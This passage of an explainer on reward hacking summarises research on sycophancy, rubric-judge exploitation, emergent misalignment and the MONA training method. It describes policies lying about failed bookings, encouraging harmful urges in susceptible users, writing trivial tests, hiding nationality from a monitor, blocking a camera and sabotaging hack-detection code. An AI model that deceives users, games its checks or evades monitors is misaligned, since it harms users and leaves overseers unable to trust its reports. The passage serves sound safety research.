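This is some of the best evidence on the subject, because real people judged the replies and the training followed common practice. But a three-minute limit is too short for reading a 5,000-token passage carefully, so a moderator with more time might catch more of the errors. Both models are also small and old. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but their arguments for the remaining ones may be more convincing.

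### Users who are easier to please

A policy usually has little information about a paid evaluator, but users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a policy can use this information. They simulated users with language models and trained Llama 3 8B on the simulated users' approval, applying KTO over several rounds with new conversations.

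When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the policy's booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users described urges such as a temptation to take drugs, and the policy learned to encourage those urges.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others suitable advice. It could distinguish the two groups because the prompt described each user's character, for example as dependent on the chatbot or as independent. The researchers report that the effect also appeared when these users were not described as gullible.

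A policy can raise its average score by giving harmful encouragement to even a small minority of users. Suppose 2% of users give 1 for harmful encouragement and 0 for good advice, while the other 98% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A policy that gives each group the response it prefers earns 1. This is only 0.02 more than good advice for everyone, so the company is unlikely to notice the change in its overall figures.

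Standard public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also did not detect the problem. When such users made up 2% of the total, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. This is worse than no effect, because the model looks safer than it is. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the policy replaced its lies with attempts to talk users out of booking, which were harder for the second model to recognise.

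The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their feedback was unrealistic. The study therefore shows that a policy can learn to single out susceptible users, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a case with real users. The release finished on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

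Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the effect of its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The weight given to users' ratings can determine whether a policy is rewarded more for flattery than for candour, even if each reward is accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the combined score, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

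OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. That response was poor evidence of whether the model was sycophantic, because users' approval was also part of the reward.

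On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also made three lasting changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when user tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the checks before release.
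- Expert testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.

A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation for the model's sycophancy, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is strong evidence that a large company can release an overoptimised model despite extensive testing. It is weaker evidence that users' thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

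### Rubrics and AI judges

AI judges face the same pressure, and their mistakes are often systematic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Common biases favour long replies, flattery and replies that vouch for their own quality. If a padded reply deserves 0.60 and gets a bonus of 0.15 for its length, it beats a concise reply that deserves 0.70, and training will keep making padding more likely.

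Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether a reply met each criterion, and everything else stayed the same between runs.

A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated what share of that credit all three models rejected.

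| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | Rejected credit, medical | Rejected credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. Using a stronger judge is therefore a countermeasure with a large measured effect, although it costs more to run.

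The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the reply only implied, and accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. On the forum, a judge might credit a reply for "explains the reset and warns that it erases preferences" when the warning is missing. Since two quite different judges shared these weaknesses, a majority vote among several judges might remove fewer mistakes than the number of judges suggests.

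Training against the rubrics made replies worse in some ways even when the judge applied the rubrics well. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's reply to the original model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's replies gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

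Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be wrong. The policy learned to write longer replies with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers did not train another policy on rubrics with more penalties.

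They found a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weaker judge, the training score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

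Other proposals change the rubric itself. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), one method leaves out random criteria at every training step, so the policy never trains against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

All the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were language models, so they may share mistakes that a doctor would notice. On individual criteria, though, the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

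### A value model as the reward

A developer might also replace the reward with a value model's forecast. Li, Li and colleagues tried this in *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026). They trained a value model on about 563,000 attempts at mathematical problems with known answers, then froze it and used its forecast for each new attempt as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

The value model separated right answers from wrong ones well, but among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower scores. With the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and almost stopped reasoning.

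They then subtracted an estimate of the length bias from the score. In its best evaluation, one policy trained on the corrected score solved 29.2% of the problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO with correct labels. But the correction was imperfect, and the policy exploited the remaining bias until its accuracy fell below that of ordinary PPO. Answers drifted shorter or longer, depending on the strength of the correction.

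The researchers stopped the decline by making the score binary:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the value model's forecast, $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold of about 0.52. A policy that raises its score from 0.6 to 0.8 by changing only the length of its answer gains 0.2 with the continuous score but nothing with the binary score, because both values are above the threshold.

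The binary score prevented a collapse, and training remained stable in all three runs. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for PPO with correct labels and 40.0% for the starting policy, so this stage of training achieved little with either reward.

A policy can still gain by pushing a wrong answer just over the threshold, and this sometimes seems to have happened. At the start, the share of answers that received a reward was at most 1 point higher than the share that was correct. By step 300, the difference grew to about 5 points. When the researchers used the correct label for a random half of the attempts, the difference ended at 1.3 points.

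### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that the reward never covered. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. For example, the model could end a program early with a signal that the test software counted as success.

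When the policy learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the policy behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks where it acted more independently.

One countermeasure was to tell the policy during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think this is because the policy no longer learned to associate cheating with being a badly behaved model. They chose tasks that were open to cheating, taught the policy how to cheat, and used test programs as evaluators. The study therefore doesn't show how often training against a moderator or an AI critic would have the same effect.

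A policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can reveal cheating, but only if training doesn't teach the policy to disguise it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show its graders the chain of thought.

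## Should a reply be rewarded for its consequences or only for approval at the time?

A developer can choose which replies a verdict affects. If the verdict at the end of a conversation counts towards the return of every earlier reply, training reinforces early replies that tend to precede good verdicts. These may include clarifying questions, but also remarks that make the moderator easier to satisfy later.

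Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic because it trains each step only on that step's own reward. An evaluator adds approval for steps that she expects to be useful later, so the policy can still learn to plan. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination, even when the evaluator can't recognise the hack.

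### The two objectives

In state $s_i$, the two methods look for the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary reinforcement learning:}\quad & r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \\
\text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $T$ is the last step, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. If both methods receive the same feedback, then $r = r^I + r^A$, and they differ only in that MONA leaves out the sum of later rewards.

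Suppose a forum user sees an error message whenever a program opens, and the assistant replies twice. The AI critic scores the first reply as soon as the assistant writes it, and the moderator's verdict is the reward for the second. The assistant can first ask which version of the program the user has, then suggest an honest fix, which works 60% of the time and earns an average verdict of 0.6. Or it can first propose to call the problem solved once the message disappears, then explain how to switch off error messages. The user confirms that the message is gone, and the moderator, who applies the agreed test, gives a verdict of 1. The critic doesn't detect the plan but scores the proposal slightly lower than the question.

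| First reply | Critic's approval | Later verdict | Ordinary objective, $\gamma = 0.9$ | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the version | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.14 | 0.6 |
| Proposes an easy test of success | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy test unless the critic scores the proposal below 0.24. Under MONA, any score below 0.6 is enough to prevent this.

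Under MONA, once a user has agreed to the easy test, training still rewards the assistant for hiding the message in its second reply, but it no longer rewards the first reply for setting this up. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA gives a policy an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The policy can therefore still gain by making the current reply look better than it is.

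The approval must not depend on how the conversation actually ends. If the critic waits for the verdict and gives the first reply 0.9 times that number, the question gets 0.54 and the easy test gets 0.90, so MONA also favours the easy test. Iterative Policy Optimization deliberately lets the reward depend on outcomes, by training single replies on a forecast fitted to observed returns.

### Coding, loans and a camera

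Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. Two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes.

In the coding setting, the policy wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's main reward was the share of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Programs written by the policy trained with MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

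The loan setting tested whether a policy would hide its reasoning. The policy summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a policy that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

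MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, according to *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper. The ordinary policy's summaries passed on the nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary policy's score fell sharply, but the MONA policy's did not.

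The monitor's penalty apparently did not cause the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the policy still left it out. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The camera setting is a small grid on which the policy earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the policy can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Approval was calculated from the intended behaviour, so the evaluator was close to ideal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for this setting, using data that the original researchers released.

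| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Higher score on its own tests, lower on separate ones | Lower score on its own tests, higher on separate ones |
| Loans | Almost perfect score, using nationality | About 0.4, the most possible without nationality |
| Camera | 91.5% hacking, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0.0% hacking, 99.9% intended behaviour |

In another test on the grid, the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. MONA can therefore remove a hack the policy has already learned, as well as make one harder to discover.

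The evidence comes from settings very different from a real conversation. The researchers designed them so that hacking would earn more reward, and none includes a user who replies. They also built an auction game for two models, but ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the expected hack, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

It is also unclear why MONA avoided easy tests in the coding setting, since an easy test can be correct. When Filan (2025) raised this in an interview, David Lindner, one of the researchers, replied that MONA gives the policy no incentive to move towards easy tests. He added that the model scoring the tests probably gave more thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If an evaluator gives the same score to an honest first step and one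 that prepares a hack, the outcome may depend on how the policy behaved before training.

### Who supplies the foresight?

A developer could automate approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. The policy learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to base its loan decisions on nationality, so the hack returned even though the optimisation was still short-sighted.

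They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. On the forum, these would be:

1. The moderator imagines finishing the conversation herself and approves replies that would help her do so.
2. She predicts how useful a reply will be if the assistant continues, without seeing what it does next.
3. She relies on a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market.
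4. She finishes the conversation herself in a realistic simulation and uses the result.
5. The assistant finishes the conversation in a simulation.
6. She waits for the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option, the moderator's own prediction, to be right in many cases. A prediction market could correctly forecast a high verdict for the easy test without showing her that the verdict would be undeserved. In a simulation that she finishes herself, the assistant's first reply could still lead her to complete the hack without noticing.

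The forum's AI critic could supply approval by scoring each reply before the user answers. The progress estimates suggested earlier for potential-based shaping would not count as approval, because the critic makes them after reading the user's answer. Shaping also doesn't change which policy is best, so a reward hack that is optimal under the original reward would still be optimal with shaping.

Approval doesn't have to be perfect. With noisy approval in the camera setting, a policy trained on single steps often failed at the task. Optimising over several steps improved performance, but optimising over too many brought the hack back. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of steps gave good results without hacking.

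In March 2026, Heath tested approval computed by learned classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best policy trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

This is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. Heath notes that a policy that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might produce either competence or hacking. Heath's figures of 91.5% and 0.0% for the original methods come from the original team's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

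The experiment also shows a problem with learning approval from examples. To train a classifier to recognise hacking, someone must first be able to label it, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise. Predicting usefulness, as the moderator does, doesn't require labelled hacks, but it depends on her foresight.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA can teach a plan only if the evaluator judges each step worthwhile in advance. In emotional support, for example, a difficult question may help only later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce the question through later rewards, while MONA rewards it only if the evaluator expects it to help.

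Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant, and it would have been difficult to teach with MONA. But they argue that a policy trained with MONA can surpass its evaluator, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. They also prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after each step, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert on the observed reward.

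Filan thinks move 37 may be a weaker example than it seems, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner welcomed the idea. The test would help measure how much performance MONA gives up, which is hard to measure in the coding and loan settings because they were built so that the highest observed reward came from hacking.

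Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They intended MONA mainly for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

### Hacks within one step and mistakes in approval

A flattering or padded reply earns its reward immediately, so MONA does not prevent it. In the coding setting, some policies wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs discouraged this.

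They argue that such hacks are easier to detect and fix, because a single step offers fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation or reach a situation the evaluator doesn't understand. They therefore advise developers to use the largest step the evaluator can judge accurately. Lindner adds that a step should be too short for the system to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan people can't reverse. On the forum, one written answer is probably a reasonable step, but a series of repairs on the user's computer may be too long.

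An evaluator who imagines the consequences of a step can also be fooled by the outcome she imagines, according to a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo that Filan put to Lindner. In the forum example, this happens if she foresees the high verdict that the easy test will bring but misses the trick. If she doesn't foresee the verdict, she has no special reason to approve of the test, and if she foresees both the verdict and the trick, she will reject it. Lindner considers the problem unlikely when a person thinks through a plan, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market.

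A commenter on the blog post asked whether the policy would learn to impress its evaluator without getting anything done. Shah replied that a weak system might sometimes take a useless step, but the evaluator would see the history before judging the next one. He also recommended showing the evaluator the immediate result of each action when the system operates a computer. On the forum, this would mean showing the critic the user's next message. The critic could then catch more mistakes, but the assistant would also have a reason to try to get pleased reactions from users.

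Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A step that earns approval for other reasons may happen to set up a hack, and a policy may pursue goals it acquired elsewhere in training.

### How short-sighted is ordinary RLHF?

RLHF usually treats each reply as a separate episode, so later feedback cannot affect that reply's reward and the optimisation is already short-sighted. For this reason, Lindner describes current RLHF as "kind of MONA already" (MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

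Approval in RLHF may also be short-sighted, unless the company asks labellers to judge how much each reply would help with the rest of the conversation, without showing them what happened next.

The protection of single-reply training disappears when training uses the return of a whole conversation, or when a reward model for single replies learns from later outcomes. It is also weaker when one reply contains many actions. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the environment responds, so a reply with five searches contains several steps. Rewarding only the final text can then reinforce all of them.

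The forum could reward the last reply according to the moderator's verdict and the earlier replies according to the critic's approval. But if the company then adjusted the critic until its scores for early replies predicted the moderator's final verdicts, the critic's approval would again depend on outcomes. To avoid this, the moderator could check the critic by judging some early replies before reading the rest of the conversation.
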